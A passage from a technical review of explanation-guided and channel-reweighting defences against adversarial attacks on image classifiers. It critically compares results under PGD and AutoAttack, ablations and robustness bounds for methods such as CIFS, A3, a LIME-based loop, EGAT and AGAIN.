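| FTA2C | 82.35% | 52.03% (+2.91) | 45.42% (+1.14) |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% (+9.54) | 47.28% (+3.00) |

Under AutoAttack, the gains from CAS and CIFS became losses. FSR kept 70% of its gain, FTA2C 39% and A3 31%. CAS and CIFS also reduced AutoAttack accuracy in all five other CIFAR-10 comparisons, which used TRADES, another variant of adversarial training called MART, or a larger network. FSR improved it in all five, but by less than one point each time. On CIFAR-100, FSR reduced AutoAttack accuracy in two of six comparisons.

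Yan and colleagues had reported that CIFS raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.00% to 46.20%. They used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, tested 2,000 images instead of the full 10,000, and again measured accuracy at the end of training. The 2026 retest is more complete, although Gonçalves and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own.

Of the modules in the table, only CAS and CIFS select channels by an explicit contribution or relevance score. The others learn what to adjust without computing an attribution for each input. These tests therefore give little support to the idea that reweighting channels by their contribution to a decision makes a network more robust.

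The remaining gains are also small compared with those from other changes. Replacing standard adversarial training with TRADES raised ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by 2.70 points without any module, and using the larger WideResNet-34-10 raised it by 3.90. The highest AutoAttack accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 comparison was 51.62%, for A3 on that larger network. Gonçalves and colleagues measured improvement over common training methods, but did not compare the modules with the leading models on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for robust image classifiers.

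### What A3's reweighting adds

A3 learns a mask $m_j$ for each channel, with values close to 0 or 1. It then compares the total activation in the masked channels, $s_2$, with the total in all channels, $s_1$:

$$q = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)} .$$

At test time, the defence multiplies masked channels by $1-q$ and the others by $q$. If the total is 1,000 and the masked channels account for 500, then $q$ is about 0.90, so the masked channels keep 10% of their activation and the others keep 90%.

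During training, A3 also produces an amplified version of the activations, with multipliers of $1+q$ and $2-q$. One extra loss penalises the network if it classifies an attacked image worse with the reduced activations than with the amplified ones. A second loss pulls the reduced outputs for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified outputs.

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the rescaling switched off, which separates its effect from that of the extra training losses.

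| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, rescaling off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, amplified | 84.16% | 50.38% | 45.92% |
| Trained with A3, reduced (normal use) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Under AutoAttack, training with A3 accounts for 2.44 of the 3.00 points gained, and rescaling adds the other 0.56. Even the amplified version, which the training is meant to make worse, is more robust than the network trained without A3. But under PGD, rescaling adds 7.10 points. This large difference suggests that rescaling mostly makes PGD less effective rather than removing adversarial examples. Gonçalves and colleagues checked A3 for the usual signs of gradient masking and report finding none.

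The module's position also affected accuracy under PGD much more than under AutoAttack. With the module after the first block of ResNet-18 instead of the last, A3 reached 52.12% under PGD, a drop of 6.54 points, and 47.02% under AutoAttack, a drop of only 0.26 points.

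## Masking features that LIME marks as spurious

The channel modules adjust a network's activations every time it classifies an image. Attributions can also guide training, so that the finished network relies less on certain parts of the image and needs no extra module. In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME to find irrelevant or unstable features, which they argue cause a disproportionate share of adversarial vulnerability. They mask these features in the training images and penalise the network for reacting to them.

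The LIME-based method also includes adversarial training, so it is hard to judge how much LIME contributes. A related 2025 study used Grad-CAM to choose the mask and left out adversarial training, so it provides better evidence of the effect of masking alone.

### Masking with Grad-CAM alone

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, trained a network with six convolutional layers, altered the training images using Grad-CAM heatmaps, and retrained the network on the result. The features here are image regions. The study compared three masks:

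- The binary mask blacks out every position where the heatmap of a ResNet-50, scaled from 0 to 1, is no higher than 0.8 times its average.
- The blurred mask replaces these positions with a blurred copy of the image.
- The difference mask darkens regions that matter more to the small network than to the ResNet-50.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the last two masks. The limits are on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, so 0.03 is slightly below the usual 8/255.

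| Mask | Attack | Limit | Original training | Retrained on masked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | FGSM | 0.01 | 28.26% | 30.37% |
| Difference | PGD | 0.01 | 8.91% | 8.26% |
| Difference | PGD | 0.03 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Blurred | PGD | 0.01 | 8.97% | 10.06% |
| Blurred | PGD | 0.03 | 0.00% | 9.91% |
| Blurred | PGD | 0.10 | 0.00% | 9.89% |

Wang, Uddin and colleagues consider the blurred mask the best of the three against PGD, but its accuracy was 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on CIFAR-100. A network that gave every image the same answer would score as well. Accuracy also hardly changed as the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.10, although a looser limit should help the attacker. The network may have stopped telling the classes apart in this test, or the attack may have malfunctioned, but neither would make the network robust.

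The difference mask improved accuracy by about two points against weak FGSM attacks but did not improve it against PGD. The binary mask improved accuracy against FGSM at every perturbation limit tested, but against PGD only at limits of 0.01 and 0.02.

### The LIME loop

Wang and colleagues start with a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way and then repeat the following steps:

1. They run LIME on the images to get a score $\beta_j$ for each input feature $x_j$.
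2. They flag a feature as spurious if it meets at least one of three conditions. It is irrelevant if $|\beta_j|$ is above a threshold but a reference ResNet-50 doesn't rely on it. It is over-sensitive if its gradient $|\partial f/\partial x_j|$ is above a threshold, again without matching importance in the reference network. It is unstable if $\beta_j$ varies too much between slightly altered copies of the image.
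3. They set the flagged features to zero in the training images.
4. They retrain the network with the loss

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 ,$$

where $L_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss on FGSM examples, and $F$ is the set of flagged features.

The loop ends when robustness or the attribution maps stop changing. The paper doesn't give the thresholds, the values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, the number of rounds or the size of the FGSM perturbations used in training.

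In a linear model, masking a feature alone leaves its weight $w_j$ unchanged, because training updates $w_j$ in proportion to $x_j$, which the mask sets to zero. An attacker can still change the feature at test time and exploit the old weight. The gradient penalty matters more for robustness than the mask does, because in a linear model it penalises $w_j^2$ and so shrinks the weight.

The choice of reference network is another weakness. Wang and colleagues describe the ResNet-50 as well trained and more interpretable, but they don't say it was adversarially trained. An ordinary ResNet-50 probably relies on many of the same brittle patterns as the ResNet-18, so comparing the two would not mark those patterns as spurious. When Ilyas and colleagues filtered training images through an ordinary network, a network trained on the filtered images had less than 1% accuracy under attack.

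It is also unclear whether the reference network affected the results. *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method and doesn't mention a reference network. Its algorithm flags every feature whose LIME score is above the threshold, which could include the most useful parts of the image. Yet the CIFAR-10 accuracies that both papers report are identical to two decimal places.

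The 2024 version also pools the flagged features from all images into one set. Masking the same pixel positions in every image would also remove useful evidence, because a position may show sky in one photograph and a dog's head in the next. Neither paper explains how the pooling avoids this. Pooling would make sense for a spam filter, where a word means much the same in every email. LIME's scores also vary between runs on the same image, so the test for instability may partly measure noise in the explanation.

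### Gains without a control for adversarial training

The table combines results from the two papers. The clean accuracies and the CIFAR-10 result under PGD at 0.03 come from the 2024 version.

| Dataset | Test | Baseline | With the LIME loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | about 87% | about 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
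| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.03 | 2.81% | 39.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | about 61% | about 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |

For the last row, Nayyem and colleagues had reported 27.61% and 41.41%. The improvement therefore grew from 13.8 to 18.9 points between the two papers, mainly because the baseline got worse. The 2026 paper claims better robustness without compromising clean accuracy, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops by about six points, which is substantial.

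The gains are large, but the baseline had only standard training, so the comparison does not separate the effects of LIME, the gradient penalty and adversarial training. In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues cite ablation studies as evidence that the method makes the model more stable and interpretable, but the paper contains none.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tested FGSM training on its own. They started FGSM from a random point within the permitted region instead of from the original image, and used a slightly larger step. On CIFAR-10, this gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 83.81% on clean images. Without the random start, accuracy under PGD was 0.00%.

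In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) repeated the comparison on a version of ResNet-18 and added two penalties that don't use explanations. One penalises large gradients for all input features. The other, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. They attacked each network using PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, again at 8/255.

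| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.03% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the original image | 85.16% | 0.02% |
| FGSM from a random start | 84.32% | 45.10% |
| FGSM with a penalty on all gradients | 77.47% | 46.69% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% |

FGSM training from a random start gave robust accuracy about six points higher than the LIME loop's 39.15%, even though the attack used to test it was more thorough and had a slightly larger perturbation limit. Clean accuracy was similar. The comparison is not controlled, because the training schedules differed and the LIME network may have trained on weaker FGSM examples. But it shows that FGSM training alone could account for the whole improvement.

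The 0.02% in the second row results from catastrophic overfitting, an abrupt form of the overfitting to FGSM described earlier. In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, accuracy under PGD fell suddenly from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The LIME loop uses the same version of FGSM but evidently avoided this failure. Its gradient penalty could be the reason, since penalising all gradients also prevented the failure at this limit. Alternatively, the FGSM changes in training may have been small enough to avoid the failure, which didn't occur at limits up to 6/255.

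A useful ablation would replace the flagged features with a random set of the same size and leave the rest of the loop unchanged. Running FGSM training without the mask or penalty would show how much those two contribute.

Wang and colleagues report no results under AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the random-start network from 45.10% to 42.80% and that of the GradAlign network from 47.58% to 44.54%, so it would probably lower the LIME network's accuracy by a few points too, or more if that network's gradients mislead PGD. The lack of an adaptive attack matters less here than it did for AmI, because the masks seem to apply only during training. The finished classifier would then be an ordinary ResNet-18, and white-box PGD already attacks all of it.

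The attacks may also be weaker than their stated limits suggest. The ordinary ResNet-18 kept 44.06% accuracy under PGD at 0.01, compared with about 9% for the ordinary network in the Grad-CAM study. The two architectures differ, but pixel scaling could also explain part of the gap. Many programs stretch the range of pixel values before the network receives them. If the attack applies its limit after this step, 0.01 corresponds to a much smaller change in the original image.

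### Higher accuracy on corrupted images

The papers also report results on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Wang and colleagues also attacked these images and averaged the accuracy over 12 of the types. The table compares these averages with the results on the original images.

| Attack | Baseline, original | Baseline, corrupted | LIME loop, original | LIME loop, corrupted |
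|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.01 | 54.29% | 70.30% | 72.59% | 87.15% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 44.06% | 50.47% | 71.41% | 84.81% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 21.95% | 22.21% | 50.05% | 82.45% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 2.81% | 1.79% | 39.15% | 60.44% |

In all four tests, the network from the LIME loop classified attacked images more accurately when they were also corrupted, by 13 to 32 percentage points, although corruption should make them harder to classify. Under FGSM at 0.01, its average accuracy on the corrupted images was higher than its accuracy on clean images, which was about 85%.

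One possible explanation is label leaking, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. It may then classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. This might explain some of the FGSM results, but the same network also scored 84.81% under PGD, and the baseline, which had no FGSM training, also did better on corrupted images at 0.01.

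Another possibility is that the networks trained on versions of the test photographs. In the Grad-CAM study, Wang, Uddin and colleagues took 90,000 images from CIFAR-10-C for training and 20,000 for testing. CIFAR-10-C contains 10,000 photographs, each in 95 versions. A random choice of 90,000 images would include about nine versions of each photograph, so almost every test photograph would also appear in the training set in another version. A network could then do well on the test by memorising photographs.

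The LIME papers don't describe how they split their data, but splitting it in the same way would help to explain their high accuracy. The Grad-CAM study gives this idea little support, because under FGSM at 0.02 its ordinary network was less accurate on corrupted images (7.20%) than on original ones (11.80%). Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who introduced CIFAR-10-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, intended it only for testing. They discourage training on the corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly whether they have trained on them.

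The 2024 paper contains a further contradiction. Without an attack, the refined network's accuracy on corrupted images levelled off at around 70%, but under PGD at 0.01 it was 90.72% for images with altered brightness and 89.32% for one type of noise. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy by 20 points. The two sets of figures probably come from different networks or different images. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the CIFAR-10-C results are not good evidence for the method.

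### A robustness bound that leaves out flagged features

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, in the form of a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. It starts from the dual-norm rule used above for linear spam filters, with gradients in place of weights. If $f_y$ is the score of the correct class and $f_j$ that of a rival class, an attack has to close the margin $f_y - f_j$, so to a first approximation it needs a change of at least

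$$\frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla (f_y - f_j)(x)\|_q} .$$

The last step of their derivation replaces the denominator with

$$\|\nabla f_y(x) \odot (1 - m)\|_q ,$$

where $m$ is 1 for flagged features and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. This removes the flagged features from the calculation. Wang and colleagues justify the step by assuming that the gradients of these features are small after refinement. But the attacker can still change the features, and many small gradients can add up to a large effect.

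Suppose the margin is 1 and the rival's score is constant. One retained feature has a gradient of 0.5, and 1,000 flagged features each have a gradient of 0.01. The table shows the bound with and without the flagged features.

| Limit on the attacker | Norm, retained feature only | Norm, all features | Claimed bound | Bound with all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change ($\ell_1$) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
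| Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) | 0.5 | 0.59 | 2 | 1.69 |
| Largest change to any feature ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.5 | 10.5 | 2 | 0.095 |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which the experiments use, the claimed bound of 2 is 21 times too high. If the scores are linear, changing every feature by 0.1 lowers the margin by $0.1 \times 10.5 = 1.05$ and flips the answer. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a bound of 2 would rule out any successful attack, because no pixel can change by more than 1. For attacks that limit the total change, leaving out the small gradients makes no difference.

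Flagging another feature can also only raise the claimed bound, even if the network stays the same. If every feature is flagged, the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite. The proof assumes small gradients but drops them from the denominator. Keeping them there would limit this effect.

Two further problems would remain even if LIME flagged no features. First, the final formula uses only the gradient of the correct class's score, but an attack can also raise the rival class's score. If each change raises the rival's score as much as it lowers the correct one, the margin shrinks twice as fast as the formula implies. Second, the derivation uses only the gradient at the original image, and the gradient may be small there but large a short distance away. A valid bound needs a limit on the gradients throughout the region the attacker can reach.

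For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, a corrected bound for one rival class is

$$\Delta_{\min} \ge \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{R + k s} ,$$

where $k$ is the number of flagged features and $s$ limits the gradient of each one. $R$ limits the sum of the absolute gradients of the retained features. Both limits refer to the gradient of $f_y - f_j$ and must hold throughout the region up to the distance that the bound guarantees. With several rival classes, the smallest of their bounds applies.

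This version gives some support to penalising small gradients. In the example, halving the gradients of the flagged features raises the bound from 0.095 to 0.18, while removing the one large gradient raises it only to 0.1. But a given reduction has the same effect in the formula whether or not LIME flagged the feature, so the formula supports gradient penalties in general. LIME would help only if reducing the influence of the features it flags harms the margin less than reducing the influence of other features. Neither paper reports how the margin changes.

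## Adding explanation penalties to adversarial training

The LIME loop masks features and then penalises their gradients. A penalty can also move weight between features without any mask. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in the training images, and a linear classifier needs a combined weight of 4 on them. The weights (4, 0) and (2, 2) give every training image the same score, but their squares add up to 16 and 8 respectively, so a penalty on squared weights spreads the weight evenly. The absolute weights add up to 4 either way, so a penalty on them favours neither. If the second pixel varied only half as much as the first, the classifier would need twice the weight on it for the same effect, and a penalty on absolute weights would favour using the first pixel alone.

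In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights. More recent methods add a penalty on whole attribution maps to adversarial training.

### Penalising input gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to each pixel:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2 .$$

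Drucker and Le Cun introduced this penalty in 1992 to help networks generalise. Attackers and explanation methods both use input gradients, so Ross and Doshi-Velez expected smoother gradients to make a network harder to fool and easier to explain.

The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers and on letters in various typefaces. The penalised networks did well against FGSM examples made for other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to $\epsilon = 0.3$, the limit used in training, but the penalty was generally better above it. However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. The conclusion that the penalty protects as well as adversarial training is therefore based on transferred attacks. It is also based on a comparison with one-step FGSM training, which often fails against PGD. The penalty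 slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed adversarial examples to 11 people. For handwritten digits, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the examples made against the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary one. So attacks on the penalised network more often had to change what the digit looked like. The study was small and included no adversarially trained network.

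One weakness of the penalty is that the gradient of the loss can be small in a vulnerable network. For logistic regression with labels ±1, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\,\frac{y\,w}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}} .$$

If the correct answer leads by 10 points, the fraction multiplies the weights by about 0.00005. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident instead of changing its weights, and an attack based on the class scores would still work.

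*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports a similar effect in an ordinary ResNet-50. The model still classified 0.25% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, and the average gradient norm for those images was 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the others. AutoAttack succeeded on every image, including those on which PGD had failed.

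### A stronger test of the gradient penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the sum of absolute gradients instead of the sum of squares. This is the right measure, by the dual-norm rule, for an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. They tested it on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a network that processes images in patches. The adversarial training used three PGD steps with a limit of 4/255.

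| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network was trained only on natural images, yet it reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, and each training batch took 63% as long. The accuracy gap nearly disappeared at smaller perturbation limits, although adversarial training for those limits might have done better.

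The result depends on the network's activation function, the non-linear step after each layer. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network jumps as the input changes. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ReLU ResNet-50 with the penalty, its clean accuracy fell sharply and its robustness barely increased. After they replaced ReLU with a smooth function, the penalty and adversarial training gave very similar results. This may explain why earlier researchers considered the penalty much weaker than adversarial training.

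### The four terms of EGAT

A small gradient limits how much the output can change, but doesn't determine which parts of the image the network uses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, tried to control both. In their method, EGAT, the features are image regions, scored by a Grad-CAM map $\Phi(x)$. The loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{adv}} + L_{\mathrm{egl}} + L_{\mathrm{reg}} .$$

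- $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on clean images.
- $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ compares each clean image $x$ with a PGD example $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ made from it. It penalises changes in the predicted probabilities and in the Grad-CAM map:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + 0.2\,\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\|_2 .$$

- $L_{\mathrm{egl}}$ penalises differences between the map and a reference mask $M(x)$ that indicates where the network should look.
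- $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ uses mixup, which blends two training images, here from the same class. The network should classify the blend correctly, and the map of the blend should match the blend of the two maps. A further penalty keeps the maps sparse.

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This term and the classification loss together form an objective very close to that of TRADES, so most of EGAT's robustness could come from a standard form of adversarial training.

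The Grad-CAM consistency term should keep an attack from shifting the network's attention, but a stable map can still highlight the background. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this and add the reference mask to address it.

Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the mask. This avoids human labelling, and they argue that it highlights object boundaries and other meaningful contrasts. But the value of a greyscale pixel is its brightness. For a black dog on snow, the mask has high values for the snow and low values for the dog, so the loss pushes the explanation towards the background.

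Chen and colleagues also tried masks drawn by people. With these, networks trained on one set of photographs were 2.0, 6.4 and 10.2 percentage points more accurate on images from three other sets. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale masks lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 5.6 points. Better masks therefore help with unfamiliar photographs, but they do not report these variants' accuracy under attack.

### What EGAT's 37% gain is measured against

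Chen and colleagues tested EGAT on two collections whose images come from different sources. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object from four datasets, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 images in ten classes from camera traps at four locations. The main comparisons all used a ResNet-50. The standard attack was PGD with 10 steps and a limit of 0.02, or about 5/255. Further tests used limits up to 0.04 and three other attacks: FGSM, a version of FGSM with many steps and momentum, and SCA, which uses an image generator to make changes that fit the image's content. They did not test EGAT against AutoAttack.

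The paper reports a 37% gain in adversarial accuracy with 16% more training time, without naming the baseline for either figure. The 37% is probably the difference in percentage points between EGAT and its two best competitors on VLCS, where EGAT averages 62.8% under PGD and they both average 25.9%. Those competitors are the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez and DRE, a method that keeps explanations consistent across data sources. On Terra Incognita, EGAT leads DRE by 28 points.

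The main comparison has two competitors, DMADA and a gradient penalty, and neither trains on adversarial examples. It leaves out standard PGD training and TRADES. Chen and colleagues classify DMADA as adversarial training, but the "adversarial" in its name refers to domain adaptation, where a second network is usually trained to tell the data sources apart. The gradient penalty was at a disadvantage because a standard ResNet-50 uses ReLU.

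Ordinary training needs two passes through the network per batch, and even a one-step attack adds two more. If training time is roughly proportional to the number of passes, the 16% figure for EGAT's training time must be relative to a method that was already slower than ordinary training.

The ablation in the table comes closer to the missing comparison. It shows accuracy under PGD for ordinary training, EGAT without the reference-mask term, and full EGAT.

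| Images | Ordinary training | EGAT without the mask term | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (VLCS) | 38.51% | 97.34% | 98.23% |
| LabelMe (VLCS) | 4.24% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 (VLCS) | 7.04% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 (VLCS) | 12.96% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
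| Location 100 | 12.13% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

Without the mask term, robust accuracy was the same or higher in six of the eight cases. Removing the adversarial term reduced the average on Terra Incognita from 50.1% to 21.5%. That is still about twice the 10.5% from ordinary training, so the mask and mixup terms may provide some protection on their own.

Chen and colleagues call the version without the mask "AT-only", but it still contains the Grad-CAM consistency term and the mixup penalties on the maps. None of their variants keeps the adversarial examples while removing all the explanation terms. The ablation therefore suggests that the mask doesn't improve robustness, but doesn't show whether the other explanation terms do.

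They concede that the simpler version is reasonable when nobody needs the explanations, but defend the mask on the grounds that it improves explanation quality. Their measurements only partly support this. The mask improved comprehensiveness in four of eight cases and sufficiency in two. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only that region remains, so lower is better.

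### What EGAT's guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a bound from PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R + O\!\left(\frac{(\kappa_f + \kappa_\Phi)\sqrt{d} + \log(1/\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $R$ is the expected adversarial loss on new data, $\hat R$ is its average on the training data, $d$ is the number of pixel values and $n$ is the number of training images. The constants $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_\Phi$ limit how fast the predictions and the explanation can change as the input changes. The theorem assumes that both limits exist and that the explanation has the same bounded size as the input gradient. Grad-CAM maps don't generally meet the last condition.

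The bound is also very loose for images. At the usual ResNet-50 input size of 224 × 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. VLCS provides at most 15,000 training images, so $\sqrt{n}$ is at most about 122. Ignoring the unknown constant hidden in $O$, the added term is at least 3.2 times $\kappa_f + \kappa_\Phi$. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is of little use unless $\kappa_f + \kappa_\Phi$ is less than about 0.3.

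A separate result compares EGAT with standard adversarial training. It assumes that each image splits into an object and a background, and that the label depends only on the object. If only the background changes, by an amount $\Delta$, then the prediction changes by at most

$$\|\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}} f\|\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{\kappa_\Phi}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

where $\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}} f$ is the gradient for the background pixels. Chen and colleagues apply this to adversarial examples too, but PGD changes the object as well as the background. They also call EGAT's predictions provably more stable than those of standard adversarial training. That would require a proof that EGAT's penalties make the gradient and $\kappa_\Phi$ smaller, whereas they only argue that the penalties should have this effect.

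### Masking the least or the most salient features

EGAT rewards concise attribution maps, but researchers disagree about whether a network should depend on fewer features or more. Several methods take opposite approaches, partly because they have different aims.

| Method | What it does in training | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency-guided training | Replaces the pixels with the smallest gradients and keeps the output similar | More faithful saliency maps |
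| SGDrop | Drops the most salient features | Higher accuracy on new images |
| AGAIN | Strengthens features linked to other classes as well | Higher clean and robust accuracy on new images |

Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi introduced saliency-guided training in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021). They reasoned that if gradients explain a prediction faithfully, irrelevant pixels should have gradients near zero. Their method replaces the lowest-gradient pixels with random values and trains the network to give nearly the same output. The method was not designed to stop attacks. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) combined saliency guidance with adversarial training for medical images, to help networks learn features that carry over to new data.

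SGDrop, from *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) by Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues, instead removes the features that the network relies on most, so that it has to learn from others. On STL10, a dataset with few labelled images, SGDrop improved accuracy by over 7% compared with an earlier form of guided dropout. On CIFAR-10 it performed about as well as the alternatives, and in some tests it didn't significantly improve a ResNet50.

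The EGAT tests also measured SGDrop's accuracy under attack. On Terra Incognita, its average accuracy under PGD was 10.5%, the same as for ordinary training. On VLCS, it averaged 24.0%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary training, but nearly all of that gain came from Caltech101. Spreading attributions more widely therefore did little for robustness in these tests, whereas spreading weights helped the malware classifiers, where the attacker could change only a few features.

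### Widening the region a robust network uses

In *AGAIN*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that adversarially trained networks rely on too small a part of the image. For each CIFAR-10 image they computed a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and measured the share of positions above half the maximum. This share averaged 54.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 51.8% for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network used the larger region on 79% of the images. The difference agrees with the sparser attributions that Chalasani and colleagues found after adversarial training, but it is small.

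Yin and colleagues then masked the regions that only the ordinary network used. Among clean images that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 84.4%, and on adversarial examples it fell from 76.9% to 72.3%. They concluded that these regions matter for clean accuracy and hardly affect robustness. Without a control that masks other regions of the same size, it is hard to tell how much of either drop was specific to these regions.

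AGAIN widens the region by reweighting channels in adversarial training. It multiplies the activations $A$ by a mixture of channel weights for the true class $y$ and a randomly chosen class $y'$:

$$\tilde A = 0.6\,A\,W^{y} + 0.4\,A\,W^{y'} .$$

Like CAS, AGAIN uses only the weights for the class that a small auxiliary classifier predicts at test time. AGAIN also blends channel means and variances between images to make the features more varied. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

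| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 84.25% | 46.56% | 45.75% | 41.69% |
| With AGAIN | 87.88% | 54.43% | 55.80% | 49.31% |
| ResNet-18, AWP | 79.45% | 54.47% | 51.17% | 49.40% |
| With AGAIN | 86.52% | 59.35% | 61.19% | 51.89% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 84.12% | 58.09% | 56.08% | 53.19% |
| With AGAIN | 90.31% | 62.43% | 68.13% | 53.59% |

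The gains in clean accuracy are substantial. But on the larger network, the robustness gain falls from 12.05 points under C&W to 4.34 under PGD and 0.40 under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, the gain over plain PGD training is larger, at 7.62 points, but the 41.69% baseline is low compared with the 44.28% that Gonçalves and colleagues obtained with the same architecture, attack and limit.

Yin and colleagues attacked the main and auxiliary classifiers together, which is a fairer test than the one in the original CAS paper. They don't report attacking the auxiliary classifier alone, the attack that did the most damage to CAS.

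Their ablation gives another reason to doubt that widening the region explains the improvement. With channel reweighting alone, AGAIN reached 52.74% under PGD and 53.97% under C&W. In their own tests, CAS reached 51.49% and 53.66%. The main difference is that AGAIN mixes in weights for a wrong class during training, which is meant to widen the region. This step seems to add about one point or less. The ablation also lists 42.36% under PGD for the baseline, whereas the main results give 46.56%, apparently for the same network.

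### Sensible-looking gradients as a cause of robustness

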